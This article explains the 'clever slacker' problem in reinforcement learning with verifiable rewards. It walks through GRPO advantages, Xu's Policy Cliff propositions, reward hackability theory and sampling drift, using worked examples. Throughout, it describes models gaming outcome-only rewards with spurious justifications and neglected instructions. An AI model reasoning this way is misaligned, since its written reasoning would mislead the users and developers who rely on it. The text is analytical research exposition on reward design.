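# The "clever slacker" problem: how language models exploit rewards that score only the final answer

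## What a model is paid for when only the answer is scored

The "clever slacker" problem is a weakness in a common method of training language models. Developers give a model a problem, let it write out some reasoning followed by an answer, and reward it when the answer is right. If the reward depends on nothing else, a correct answer gets the same reward whether the reasoning before it is careful, botched or missing. The model can therefore learn to write responses that get the reward but leave out something its developers wanted.

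The phrase "clever slacker" comes from Xu's *The Policy Cliff* (July 2025), a theoretical paper from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. Xu applies it to two behaviours. The first is spurious reasoning, in which the model reaches the right answer by a guess or shortcut and then writes a justification that is flawed or played no part in producing the answer. The second is neglect of instructions, as when a model gives correct content in the wrong format, length or language because the reward covered only correctness. Xu writes that the behaviour is "sometimes termed" the clever slacker phenomenon but cites no source, and as of December 2026 no other paper appears to have adopted the phrase.

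The idea is older than the nickname. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) collected cases in which a trained system met the literal terms of its objective without achieving the intended outcome. They compared these with a student who gets the right answers by copying someone else's homework, without learning the material. Xu adds a reason to worry about this in language models particularly. In Go or chess, the moves that lead to a win matter little, but people read and rely on a language model's output, so a flaw in how it reaches an answer is a flaw in the product. The argument assumes only that training makes rewarded responses more likely, not that the model is lazy or cunning, as the nickname suggests.

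### From prompt to update

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary based on the text so far, and the software draws one, appends it, and repeats. In reinforcement learning, the text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the language model is the policy, the rule that gives each possible action a probability. Xu points out that the next state is always the old text plus the chosen token, so the only randomness comes from drawing the token from the model's probabilities.

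Models trained for mathematics or programming usually write a chain of thought, the reasoning text that comes before the final answer. The model chooses the tokens in this text the same way it chooses any others.

Until recently, rewards usually came from a reward model, a second neural network trained to predict human preferences. *Tulu 3* (2024), an account of how to train an openly documented model, kept the same training objective but replaced the reward model with a program that gives a fixed reward if it can verify the answer and zero otherwise. *Tulu 3* named this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, and noted that earlier work had done much the same for mathematics alone. In mathematics the program compares the final answer with an answer key, and in programming it runs the code against tests. *F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) describes RLVR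 as now a standard way of training language models.

The Chinese company DeepSeek described one such run in detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Using a template, DeepSeek instructed the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. At each training step, the system sampled 16 responses to each of 32 questions. Over 10,400 steps, this came to about 5.3 million graded responses. DeepSeek based the reward on the final answer, "without imposing constraints on the reasoning process itself".

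To turn rewards into changes in the model, DeepSeek used an algorithm that it had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), group relative policy optimization (GRPO). An older method, PPO, needed an extra network to estimate how much reward to expect from a given prompt. GRPO instead samples a group of responses to the same prompt and uses the group's average as the benchmark. Each response receives an advantage:

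advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The update raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. A clipping rule limits how much a single update can change these probabilities.

Most versions also include a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. *DéjàQ* (2026) gives the usual objective, which is to maximise the average of

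reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ reference model)

where the reference model is ordinarily the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The divergence is the average, over the trained model's own responses, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities. Suppose training has made some response eight times as likely as it was under the reference model. The logarithm of eight is about 2.1, so with the coefficient β at 0.04, as in *DeepSeekMath*, that response contributes a deduction of roughly 0.08. *DeepSeek-R1* set β to 0.001, which shrinks the deduction to 0.002, and also replaced the reference model with the latest version of the trained model every 400 steps. Set against a reward of 1 for a correct answer, that is a very weak pull, though a weak pull can still matter between responses that earn the same.

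### One prompt, four responses

Take the question of what remainder 7^100 leaves when divided by 5, and suppose that the model produces these four responses.

| Response | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 7 leaves 2; 2^4 = 16 leaves 1; 100 = 4 × 25; so the remainder is 1 | 1 | +0.577 |
| "7^100 is odd, and odd numbers leave 1"; so the remainder is 1 | 1 | +0.577 |
| "1", with no reasoning | 1 | +0.577 |
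| "2" | 0 | −1.732 |

The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433, which gives the advantages in the last column. The first response is a proof, while the second relies on a false rule, since 7 itself is odd and leaves a remainder of 2. Both receive the same reward on this question, but if the exponent were 101, the first response's method would give the correct remainder, 2, and the second's rule would still give 1.

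When the reward depends only on the outcome, *DeepSeekMath* assigns each token in a response that response's advantage. The tokens of "odd numbers leave 1" get the same +0.577 as the tokens of "2^4 = 16 leaves 1". If the fourth response had been a good derivation with a slip in its last line, the update would have made the good steps less likely along with the slip. *DeepSeekMath* does divide each response's contribution by its length, so a token in a short response is weighted more heavily than a token in a long one, but this weighting doesn't depend on whether the reasoning was sound.

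If the fourth response had also ended in "1", all the rewards would have equaled the mean, every advantage would have been zero, and the rewards would not have changed the model. The same happens when every response fails, so *LoRA Scaffolded Policy Optimization (LSPO)* (2026) treats mixed groups, which contain both correct and incorrect responses, as the normal condition for learning. Plyusov and colleagues give a formula for the probability of a mixed group. For a model that answers this prompt correctly three times in four, in groups of four, the probability is 1 − 0.75^4 − 0.25^4, or about 68%. At a success rate of 99%, it falls to about 4%. So once a model reliably gets a question right, the reward has almost no further effect on how it does so, and a false rule that happens to work on that question can persist.

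Real training runs are slightly more complex than this example. *DeepSeek-R1* rewarded accuracy and, with equal weight, the use of tags around the reasoning. Suppose that all the responses in the example except the bare "1" use the tags. The rewards become 2, 2, 1 and 1, and the advantages become +1, +1, −1 and −1, so the update now discourages the bare correct answer as strongly as the wrong one. But the proof and the false rule still earn the same reward, and because the format reward depends on the tags and not on the text between them, the bare answer would earn that reward too if it included a line of filler inside tags.

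### Outcome rewards and process rewards

The obvious remedy is to score the reasoning as well. An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is judged correct, while a process reward depends on the quality of the steps. *DeepSeekMath* tried both. In its process version, a trained model gives a score at the end of each step, and the algorithm normalises these scores across the group. Each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later ones. With a competent scorer, the step "odd numbers leave 1" would count against the second response even though the answer is right. On a 1.3-billion-parameter model, the process version did better than the outcome version on two mathematics benchmarks.

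Yet DeepSeek left process rewards and all other neural reward models out of the reasoning training in *DeepSeek-R1*. The paper reports that such models were susceptible to reward hacking during large-scale training, meaning the policy found ways to score well without doing what the developers intended, and that retraining them to keep up takes computing power and complicates the pipeline. Human labelling does not remove the difficulty either, since *DeepSeekMath* reports that about 20% of the labels are wrong in PRM800K, a collection of step-by-step judgements by well-trained annotators.

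An answer key takes almost no effort to apply, gives the same result every time, and leaves little room for dispute about which answers count as correct. Developers also don't have to write worked solutions for the model to imitate. DeepSeek saw this as an advantage because it hypothesized that human reasoning patterns might limit what a model could discover. The results gave developers little reason to try other methods. During training, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained without any human demonstrations of reasoning, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% accuracy on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition.

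*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) argues for checkable rewards on the grounds that a model cannot trick a compiler or a formal proof checker, and that a deterministic check removes the gap between the reward and what it stands for. The first claim is more convincing for proof checkers than for the test suites that usually grade code. The second is true only if a correct answer is all that anyone wanted. A program that compares "1" with "1" measures correctness perfectly without checking whether the reasoning was sound. The survey does acknowledge that a verdict of right or wrong carries very little information, and it names verifiable partial credit as the main open problem. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) likewise judges RLVR effective in domains where answers can be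 checked, but its list of side effects includes a drift away from following instructions, the second of Xu's two behaviours.

### Underspecified and misspecified rewards

A reward is underspecified if it gives equal scores to behaviours that the designer would rank differently, and misspecified if it scores a behaviour the designer rejects above one the designer wants. The reward in the running example is underspecified, because the proof and the false rule both score 1. If the answer key wrongly listed the remainder as 2, the reward would be misspecified, and training would favour the wrong answer over the proof. *Learning to Generalize from Sparse and Underspecified Rewards* (Agarwal, Liang and colleagues, 2019) gives an early example of an underspecified reward. A system had to translate the question of which nation won the most silver medals into a small program and run it on a medal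 table. The United States led the table in silver medals, gold medals and overall rank, so programs that looked up any of the three returned the right country and received full reward. Krakovna and colleagues describe a misspecified reward in a boat-racing game, where an agent received points for hitting green blocks along the course and learned to circle through the same blocks instead of finishing the race.

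Writers do not use "underspecified" and "misspecified" consistently. Xu calls the rewards behind the clever slacker both. A forum post, *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, defines "misspecified-reward exploitation" as earning a high reward by any strategy that the developers would have preferred not to reward. This definition covers ties as well as reversals.

The distinction is worth keeping, but it is clearer for single responses than for whole policies. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) compares policies by their average reward. It calls one reward a simplification of another if it ties some policies that the other ranks differently, but never reverses the order of two policies or breaks a tie. Two rewards are hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. The paper's main theorem is that, once every policy that chooses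 its actions at random is allowed, any two rewards are hackable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same average reward.

Suppose one policy answers 80% of questions correctly, always by sound reasoning, and another answers 90% correctly, always by shortcuts. Scored against an answer key, they average 0.8 and 0.9, so the second ranks higher. A developer who values a sound derivation as much as a correct answer would score them 1.6 and 0.9 and prefer the first. Every correct response gets the same reward from the answer key, but the resulting ranking is the reverse of the developer's because the shortcuts work more often.

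## The proof that an incomplete reward can leave a better policy unchosen

The two policies just compared earn different amounts from the answer key. Xu's central result, Proposition 3.1, deals with a simpler case, in which good and poor behaviour earn exactly the same. It divides what the designer wants into two parts:

true reward = training reward + missing reward

The training reward is what the program scores, usually the correctness of the final answer. The missing reward covers anything else the designer wanted, such as sound reasoning or the format the user asked for. Xu proves that, under three conditions, a policy optimal for the training reward falls short of the best possible true reward.

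### Value, Q-value and advantage

The value of a state (the text so far) under a given policy is the total reward the policy will collect from there on, averaged over its random choices. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the value of a half-written solution is the probability that the model will finish it with a correct answer.

The Q-value of a token is the average total reward if the model writes that token next and then carries on as usual. The advantage of the token is its Q-value minus the value of the state, so it measures how much better or worse the token is than the policy's ordinary behaviour at that point. (The advantage in GRPO is a rough, rescaled estimate of the same thing.)

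These quantities depend on how the policy would continue. Optimal Q-values instead assume the best possible continuation. A token is optimal if no other token has a higher optimal Q-value, and a policy is optimal if it writes only optimal tokens.

To keep the arithmetic short for the question about 7^100, suppose the opening words determine the rest of the response, so choosing an opening means choosing one of the four responses. Let the missing reward be 1 for a sound derivation of the correct answer and 0 for anything else, and suppose the trained policy always uses the false rule about odd numbers.

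| Opening | Training Q-value | Missing Q-value | True Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The proof | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| The false rule | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The bare "1" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The wrong answer "2" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The policy has the same values as the false rule, which are 1 under the training reward, 0 under the missing reward and 1 under the true reward. The proof's advantage is therefore 0 under the training reward and +1 under the other two.

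### The three conditions and the proof

The proposition covers any policy that is optimal for the training reward. It requires a state and an action that meet these conditions:

1. The action is optimal under the training reward.
2. The action has a positive advantage under the missing reward, given how the trained policy would continue.
3. The trained policy has some chance of reaching the state.

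In the example, the state is the bare prompt and the action is the opening of the proof.

The proof rests on the fact that the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. For any fixed policy, the true value of a state is its training value plus its missing value, and the same holds for Q-values. Subtracting one from the other gives

true advantage = training advantage + missing advantage

The chosen action has zero training advantage because it is optimal for the training reward, and the policy already collects as much of that reward as it can from that state. The missing advantage is positive by assumption, so the true advantage is positive too. Xu then applies the policy improvement theorem, a standard result in reinforcement learning. If an action has a positive advantage in some state, changing the policy only to take that action there raises the policy's value in that state. Since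 the original policy sometimes reaches the state, the change also raises the policy's average value over all prompts.

Text only grows as the model writes, so a response reaches a given state at most once. The change therefore raises the average true reward by the probability of reaching that state times the advantage. If one prompt in a thousand is the question about 7^100, replacing the false rule with the proof raises the average true reward by 0.001. Both policies earn the same training reward, so it gives no reason to prefer the better one.

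The proposition applies even to a model that reasons soundly 99% of the time. If the policy writes the proof in a share p of its responses and uses the false rule in the rest, its missing value is p and the proof's advantage is 1 − p, which is positive for every p below 1.

The argument doesn't require optimality under the training reward. No real language model is perfectly optimal for an answer key, because it gives every token some probability, including the tokens of wrong answers. But for any policy, the true advantage is the sum of the training advantage and the missing advantage. Suppose a policy always reasons unsoundly, and let a and b be the success rates of sound and unsound reasoning. Switching to sound reasoning has a training advantage of a − b. If the designer gives a sound derivation the same credit as a correct answer, and only when the answer is right, the missing advantage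 is a. With the earlier success rates of a = 0.8 and b = 0.9, the training advantage is −0.1 and the missing advantage is +0.8, so the true advantage is +0.7. The proposition doesn't cover this case, because sound reasoning is no longer optimal under the training reward, but its conclusion still holds.

### How a tiny bonus can change the chosen response

Proposition 3.1 shows that a better policy can earn the same training reward as a worse one. Xu's other main result is about how easily the choice between such policies can change.

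The proof first limits how much a change in rewards can change the optimal Q-values. Xu uses a discount factor, a number below 1 that multiplies a reward once for each token of delay. If each reward changes by at most ε, each optimal Q-value changes by at most ε / (1 − discount factor), or 100ε when the discount factor is 0.99. A Q-value is the sum of an immediate reward, which changes by at most ε, and discounted later values, so the largest change in any Q-value is at most ε plus 0.99 times that same largest change. The bound may be loose, but it shrinks to zero along with ε.

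The optimal choice, however, can change abruptly when the reward changes slightly. Suppose that several actions tie for best in some state and a rule picks one of them. By Proposition 2.9, an arbitrarily small change to the reward can make a different one of the tied actions the only optimal one. To prove this, Xu raises the optimal Q-value of that action by ε and calculates which reward would produce the new Q-values. The required change in reward is never more than ε × (1 + discount factor), which is less than 2ε. The raised action is now better than the other tied actions by ε, and actions that were already worse remain worse.

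Proposition 2.10 gives the same result for a policy that divides its probability evenly among the tied actions. If m actions tie and one of them gets a small bonus, the policy moves by (m − 1)/m in total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. In the running example, the proof, the false rule and the bare "1" tie. A bonus of 0.001 for the false rule raises its probability from one third to 1, a distance of two thirds. A bonus of 0.000001 would have the same effect, and either bonus would move the policy just as far if it went to the proof instead.

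But a small bonus cannot make the wrong answer optimal. The wrong answer earns 1 less than the others, so some reward in this example would have to change by at least 0.5 to close the gap. The "cliff" in the title of Xu's paper separates responses that earn the same reward, so it is much more relevant to slack reasoning than to ordinary errors.

These propositions describe policies that have already reached an optimum, whereas training moves a model by small steps. The effect of a tiny bonus during training depends on the algorithm. Suppose GRPO samples four correct responses and one earns 1.001 instead of 1. The group's standard deviation is about 0.0004, and dividing by it gives the favoured response an advantage of +1.732 and the others −0.577. These are the advantages from the earlier example with the signs reversed, so in this group a bonus of 0.001 has as much effect as the difference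 between a right and a wrong answer. If one of the other three responses is wrong, the same bonus separates the advantages of two correct responses by only about 0.002.

Xu acknowledges that a static analysis leaves out the dynamics of training, and suggests that random sampling and noisy updates act as a constant source of small perturbations. Xu also experimented on a 72-billion-parameter model that handles images and text, using three reward models to score its responses, one for safety, one for human values and one for general prompts. Xu trained two versions on identical data but slightly modified the safety reward model for one. Their scores on several safety and human-values benchmarks differed considerably. Removing about 200 ambiguous prompts from the training data also made a large difference. Both results are consistent with the theory but are weak evidence for it. Xu compares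 one trained model per setting and notes elsewhere that results commonly vary from run to run, so some of the difference could be ordinary variation. Xu also did not check whether the responses involved had tied under the original rewards.

Xu's Proposition 3.2 shows how to use the same sensitivity to break ties on purpose. A further result shows that entropy regularisation, a bonus for keeping the policy random, removes the jumps.

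### Why right-or-wrong rewards create so many ties

Ties matter because they are almost everywhere when the reward is 0 or 1 and there is no discounting. The optimal Q-value of a token is 1 if any continuation can still reach the correct answer within the length limit, and 0 if none can. At the start of a response to the question about 7^100, nearly every token in the vocabulary has a value of 1. A response could begin with "7", "Let" or an irrelevant word like "Bananas" and still end in the right answer. Even a false step ties with a valid one, because the model could correct the mistake in the next line. The optimal Q-values differ only when the model commits to a final answer. Xu makes the general point that equal rewards at the end of a response give equal values to the choices that led to them.

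*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives a small example of ties between whole policies, in which three of five possible outputs are correct. A policy that always produces the first correct output has an average reward of 1. So does a policy that produces the three correct outputs 20%, 44% and 36% of the time, as does any other policy that produces only correct outputs. Infinitely many policies therefore share the maximum average reward, and the reward alone cannot distinguish them, although a KL penalty can.

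The reward can still distinguish between ways of reasoning during training, because training measures what the current model achieves, whereas optimal Q-values describe what a perfect continuation could achieve. Suppose one opening leads this model to the right answer nine times in ten and another leads it there half the time. Both openings have an optimal Q-value of 1, but their Q-values for this model are 0.9 and 0.5, so the update will favour the first.

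The tie takes effect once the model succeeds about equally often either way, especially when it nearly always succeeds, because most groups then contain only correct responses. *Reasoning Arena* (2026) notes that some training systems discard such groups and generate new ones to fill the batch.

### What the proof leaves open

Under Proposition 3.1, a better policy exists if the trained policy leaves out something the designer wanted and could have supplied it without lowering its training reward. A policy that always writes the proof is equally optimal for the training reward, and it does not meet the proposition's condition. The proposition's proof gives no reason to expect training to produce a policy that omits the proof rather than one that always writes it.

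The conclusion also follows partly from the definitions. The true reward includes whatever the training reward omits, so a policy that neglects the omitted part is unlikely to be the best one. That the designer could have had the better policy without giving up any correct answers is more informative.

Xu's commentary assumes that the model prefers less effort, a premise that is not in the mathematics. Xu calls the slack model "perfectly rational in choosing the path of least resistance" and describes guessing an answer and then justifying it as a low-effort strategy. But the training reward has no term for effort. The proof and the bare "1" both earn a reward of 1, so an agent that only maximizes reward has no reason to prefer either. Models may well prefer less effort in real training, but that preference would have to come from something other than the score for a correct answer.

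The closest thing to such a penalty in Xu's model is the discount factor, which must be strictly below 1. Suppose it is 0.99 and the proof takes 40 tokens. The correct answer at the end is worth 0.99^40, or about 0.67, while an immediate "1" is worth the full 1. This favours the slack response, but it also breaks the tie. The proof's opening is no longer optimal under the training reward, so Proposition 3.1 doesn't apply to it. Xu's claim that short and long paths to the same answer are equally optimal is true only if we ignore the discount.

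The repair is to remove the discount. Xu already assumes a maximum text length, which keeps every value finite without one. Outcome-reward GRPO does not discount either, since it assigns the whole response's advantage to every token. But removing the discount also removes the preference for short responses, so the formal model cannot have both an exact tie between the proof and the bare answer and a built-in penalty for length.

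Even with the discount, the bare answer is not the best policy for the true reward. The proof earns about 1.34 (0.67 for the answer and 0.67 for the derivation), while the bare answer earns 1. So the three conditions are sufficient for the conclusion but not necessary.

A smaller example shows the same thing without any discount. Suppose every response has two tokens. The first is "x" or "o", and the second is "y" or "o". The training reward is 1 for every response, and the missing reward is 1 only for "x" followed by "y". The trained policy always writes "o" twice, and if something made it begin with "x", it would still write "o" next.

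| Text so far | Does the policy reach it? | Alternative token | Missing advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | "x" | 0 |
| "o" | Yes | "y" | 0 |
| "x" | No | "y" | +1 |

Writing "x" first gains nothing, because the policy would then write "o", and writing "y" after "o" gains nothing either. The only token with a positive advantage is "y" after "x", but the policy never reaches that state, so no state and action meet all three conditions. Yet the policy earns a true reward of 1, and it would earn 2 if it made both changes at once, writing "x" and then "y".

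Sound reasoning can have this structure. A valid first step followed by a guess may earn no credit as a derivation, so a model that would guess anyway gains nothing from the valid step. Real models give every token some probability, which technically restores the conditions. If the policy writes "x" 1% of the time and follows it with "y" 1% of the time, the advantage of "x" at the start is 0.0099. But if credit required ten such tokens in a row, each with a probability of 1%, the advantage of the first would be about 10^-18. A better policy would still exist, but adding the missing reward to the training reward would give its first step almost no advantage.

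### When a tie becomes a reversal

Xu compares policies that are already optimal for the training reward. Skalse and colleagues ask whether any move from one policy to another, optimal or not, can raise one reward while lowering the other. The answer depends on which policies the comparison includes.

The first case has one prompt and four policies, each of which always gives a different one of the four responses about 7^100. The training rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, and the true rewards are 2, 1, 1 and 0. No two policies are in opposite orders under the two rewards, and the false rule and the bare "1", which tie under the true reward, also tie under the training reward. The only change to the ranking is that the answer key gives the proof the same reward as the two slack responses. For this restricted set of policies, the training reward is therefore a simplification of the true reward, and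 the two rewards form an unhackable pair.

If policies can choose at random, the same two rewards become hackable and the answer key is no longer a simplification. A policy that writes the proof 90% of the time and answers "2" otherwise has a training reward of 0.9 and a true reward of 1.8. One that always uses the false rule has a training reward of 1 and a true reward of 1, so the policy with the higher training reward has the lower true reward. Excluding policies with poor training rewards doesn't help. If the first policy writes the proof 99% of the time, its rewards are 0.99 and 1.98, and the order is still reversed. Skalse and colleagues prove that their impossibility theorem still holds when policies are restricted to those within any fixed distance of the best training reward.

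The example also shows why the theorem holds. The training reward is the share of proofs plus the share of other correct responses, and the true reward is the same sum with the share of proofs counted twice. If a policy gives all three kinds of response a reasonable probability, its share of proofs can rise by 10 percentage points while its share of other correct responses falls by 15 and its share of wrong answers rises by 5. The training reward then falls by 0.05 and the true reward rises by 0.05. In the general proof, average reward is a linear function of how often a policy takes each action in each state, so policies with equal reward lie on a flat surface. Unless the surfaces for the two rewards coincide, some small change to a policy raises one reward and lowers the other. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) rederives the theorem as a special case of a broader theory that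 also covers errors in an agent's model of its environment.

Randomness is not necessary once there are several prompts. Suppose there are three questions. One policy answers two of them with proofs and gets the third wrong, for a training total of 2 and a true total of 4. Another answers all three correctly by shortcuts, for totals of 3 and 3, so it ranks higher in training but lower in true reward. With n questions, and policies that always give the same response to the same question, scoring by the answer key avoids every such reversal only if a sound derivation is worth at most 1/(n − 1) as much as a correct answer, which is a thousandth as much when there are 1,001 questions.

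Skalse and colleagues use a cleaning robot to show when an incomplete reward is safe. The robot's owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally. A reward for only the attic and bedroom is safe because it never ranks one clean room above two. A reward for only the attic is unsafe because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. A reward can safely omit things only if together they matter no more than any single thing it includes. Few designers who care about sound reasoning would accept that, across thousands of training questions, it matters no more than one correct answer.

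For finite sets of policies, Skalse and colleagues prove that some proxy always differs from the true reward without reversing how it ranks any two policies, and still distinguishes between some of them. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects a minor oversight in this theorem, which fails when the policies' rates of visiting states and taking actions all lie on a single line. This is always the case with only two policies. A proxy can then only rank them the same way as the true reward, reverse them, or tie them, and a tie would make the proxy useless.

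The proof of that theorem helps connect the two papers. It changes the true reward gradually until some pair of policies is about to swap places, and just before they swap, they tie. A tie therefore lies between agreement and reversal, and Xu's tiny bonuses turn it into a reversal. If the false rule earns 1.001, the training reward ranks it above the proof, and the rewards are hackable even for the original four policies. An underspecified reward always has misspecified rewards arbitrarily close to it.

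Knowing that a pair of rewards is hackable is not enough to predict what training will do. Skalse and colleagues make no assumption about the path that training takes, and write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". They consider their definition arguably too strict, because it counts policies with low training reward and high true reward that training would probably never find. They worry more about such policies when they are simple, because these could appear early and lead designers to trust the training reward before further training makes the true reward fall. A model that at first reasons soundly but makes frequent mistakes would fit this description.

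*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) loosens the definition by comparing only two policies, the reference model and the policy that is optimal for the training reward. Suppose the optimal policy always uses the false rule, so its training reward and the designer's reward are both 1. If the reference model wrote the proof 60% of the time and gave wrong answers otherwise, its training reward was 0.6 and its designer's reward was 1.2, so training has made the model worse by the designer's standard. If it wrote the proof only 40% of the time, those rewards were 0.4 and 0.8, so training has improved both. Proposition 3.1 applies to the trained policy in either case, because it compares that policy with the best one available, which earns a designer's reward of 2, rather than with the reference model.

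## What decides between responses that earn the same

Suppose a model reaches the right answer equally often by sound and unsound reasoning, so that a equals b. Rewarding correct answers then favours neither kind, so something else must determine whether p, the share of responses that reason soundly, rises or falls. The main candidates are the model's tendencies before training, chance in which responses the training run samples, and any penalty for long responses. The first two can favour either kind of reasoning, while a length penalty reliably favours shorter responses.

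### The habits of the starting model

Many training runs include a KL penalty for departing from the reference model. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the policy that maximises reward minus β times the divergence. Take one prompt and treat the probability of each possible response as a variable, with the constraint that the probabilities sum to 1. At the maximum, shifting a sliver of probability from one response to another gains nothing, which means that

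reward − β × log(probability / reference probability)

has the same value for every response. Rearranging gives

optimal probability ∝ reference probability × exp(reward / β)

All correct responses earn a reward of 1, so this formula multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. Suppose that before training, 6% of a model's responses to a prompt were correct but slack, 2% were correct and sound, and the rest were wrong.

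| | Slack and correct | Sound and correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6% | 2% | 92% |
| Optimum with β = 0.5 | 29.3% | 9.8% | 60.9% |
| Optimum with β = 0.2 | 69.6% | 23.2% | 7.2% |
| Optimum with β = 0.04 | 75% | 25% | almost 0% |

The ratio of slack to sound is 3 to 1 in every row. If the model had mostly reasoned soundly before training, the formula would have preserved that too. When a equals b, p at the optimum is the same as it was before training.

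Xu correctly describes the KL penalty as a tie-breaker that guides training towards the optimal policy closest to the base model, but the base model may not be a good guide to sound reasoning. In the example, the closest policy that is always correct keeps the 3 to 1 ratio of slack to sound responses and has a divergence of 2.53. The divergence is 2.81 for a policy that gives only the slack correct responses and 3.91 for one that gives only the sound ones. With β at 0.04, the deductions are 0.101, 0.113 and 0.156. The policy that always reasons soundly gets the largest deduction only because the base model rarely reasoned that way.

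The penalty also makes the change at Xu's cliff gradual. Without the penalty, a tiny bonus for one of several tied responses makes that response the only optimal one, whereas with it the bonus multiplies the ratio by exp(bonus / β). A bonus of 0.001 for slack responses changes the ratio from 3 to about 3.1 when β is 0.04. When β is 0.001, the value in *DeepSeek-R1*, the same bonus raises the ratio to about 8.2, so a small bonus can still have a large effect if the penalty is weak. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, prove more generally that, for any fixed penalty strength, a large enough difference in reward puts nearly all the probability on one strategy. Their result needs rewards that differ, so it doesn't apply to an exact tie.

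Replacing the reference model partway through training, as DeepSeek did every 400 steps, also weakens the anchor to the original model, because the penalty then preserves whatever ratio of slack to sound responses the model has reached by that point.

Some of this tendency to keep old habits remains even without a KL penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given answers, with reinforcement learning using GRPO, a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty. At the same performance on a new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning had moved less from their starting point. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute this to sampling, because reinforcement learning reweights responses that the model already produces, whereas imitation can pull it towards responses it would never have given.

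Shenfeld and colleagues also built a small test with many equally correct solutions. A network was given an image of a digit and had to name any digit of the same parity, so "2" and "8" were both correct for an image of a 4. Reinforcement learning again kept the network closer to the original than training it to imitate arbitrarily chosen correct labels did. But when they calculated which correct labels minimised the divergence from the original network and trained a network to imitate those, it retained more of its earlier abilities than the one trained by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning therefore seems not to find the solution closest to the original network.

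That gap could matter when sound responses are a minority. In the example with 6% and 2%, losing every sound response adds only 0.29 to the smallest possible divergence. A policy can therefore stay close to its starting point by this measure and still no longer produce sound reasoning on the prompt.

### How sampling can eliminate one kind of correct response

The formula for the optimum doesn't describe how training gets there. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, show how a series of small updates can destroy the ratio that the optimum would preserve. They give each kind of correct response a single logit, a score that the software converts into a probability. In their analysis, each GRPO update raises the logit of a correct kind by the learning rate times A times the number of times that kind appears in the group, where A is the advantage of a correct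 response. In a group of K responses, the expected number of appearances is K times the kind's probability. The logarithm of the ratio between two kinds is the difference between their logits, so on average an update changes it by

learning rate × A × K × (slack probability − sound probability)

If slack responses have a probability of 6% and the other kind 2%, a group of 16 contains on average 0.96 slack responses and 0.32 of the other kind, so the slack logit rises three times as fast. The ratio between the two probabilities would stay at 3 to 1 only if both logits rose by the same amount. Instead it grows, which gives slack responses a larger lead in the next group.

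If the two kinds of response start out equally common, the average change is zero, but real groups seldom contain equal numbers of each. When one kind happens to be more common in one group, it is more likely to be more common in the next. Lochab and colleagues compare this to Pólya's urn, in which every draw of a coloured ball adds more balls of that colour. The urn's proportions settle at some random value, however, while the ratio between the two kinds of response keeps growing as long as A is positive.

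Lochab and colleagues treat A as a constant, which overstates the drift late in training. In a large group with success rate s, A is √((1 − s)/s), so the drift is proportional to √(s(1 − s)) times the difference between the two kinds' shares of the correct responses. If those shares are 75% and 25% and the group has 16 responses, the average change in the log-ratio is 2.2 learning rates at a success rate of 8%, 4.0 at 50%, and 0.8 at 99%. Most of the drift therefore happens while the model still gets the question wrong fairly often. It stops once the model always succeeds, so it can't eliminate any sound responses that remain by then.

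To test the mechanism, Lochab and colleagues simulated a policy with 20 possible outputs, three of them correct, and trained it for 300 steps. When the correct outputs began in the ratio 4 to 2 to 1, or a milder 1.5 to 1.2 to 1, the one that started out most common came to dominate in all five runs. When all three began equal, one still came to dominate in every run, but which one depended on chance. The first output dominated in three runs and each of the others in one. The total probability of a correct answer stayed high throughout, so tracking accuracy alone would not have revealed the change.

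A kind of response that becomes rare enough stops appearing in the samples. If its probability is 2%, a group of 16 samples contains at least one example about 28% of the time, and at 0.1% only 1.6% of the time. Lochab and colleagues call this disappearance irreversible, because a response that never appears can't earn a reward.

In *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026) measured how often a rare kind of correct response recovers. Their simulated policy had 300 possible responses, including two sets of correct ones. Across 900 runs, they varied the size of one set, the number of responses sampled at each step, and the strength of a KL penalty. In 832 runs, one set became so rare within 1,000 steps that the expected number of its responses per group fell below one. Only 2.6% of these sets rose back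 above that level in the next 200 steps.

The starting scores that Li and colleagues describe imply that the policy was already correct at least 93% of the time, so a high initial success rate did not prevent the loss. The KL penalty did not prevent it either, even though the optimum of the penalised objective preserves the ratio between equally rewarded responses. One likely reason is that GRPO estimates the divergence from sampled responses, so a kind of response that is no longer sampled contributes nothing to the estimate.

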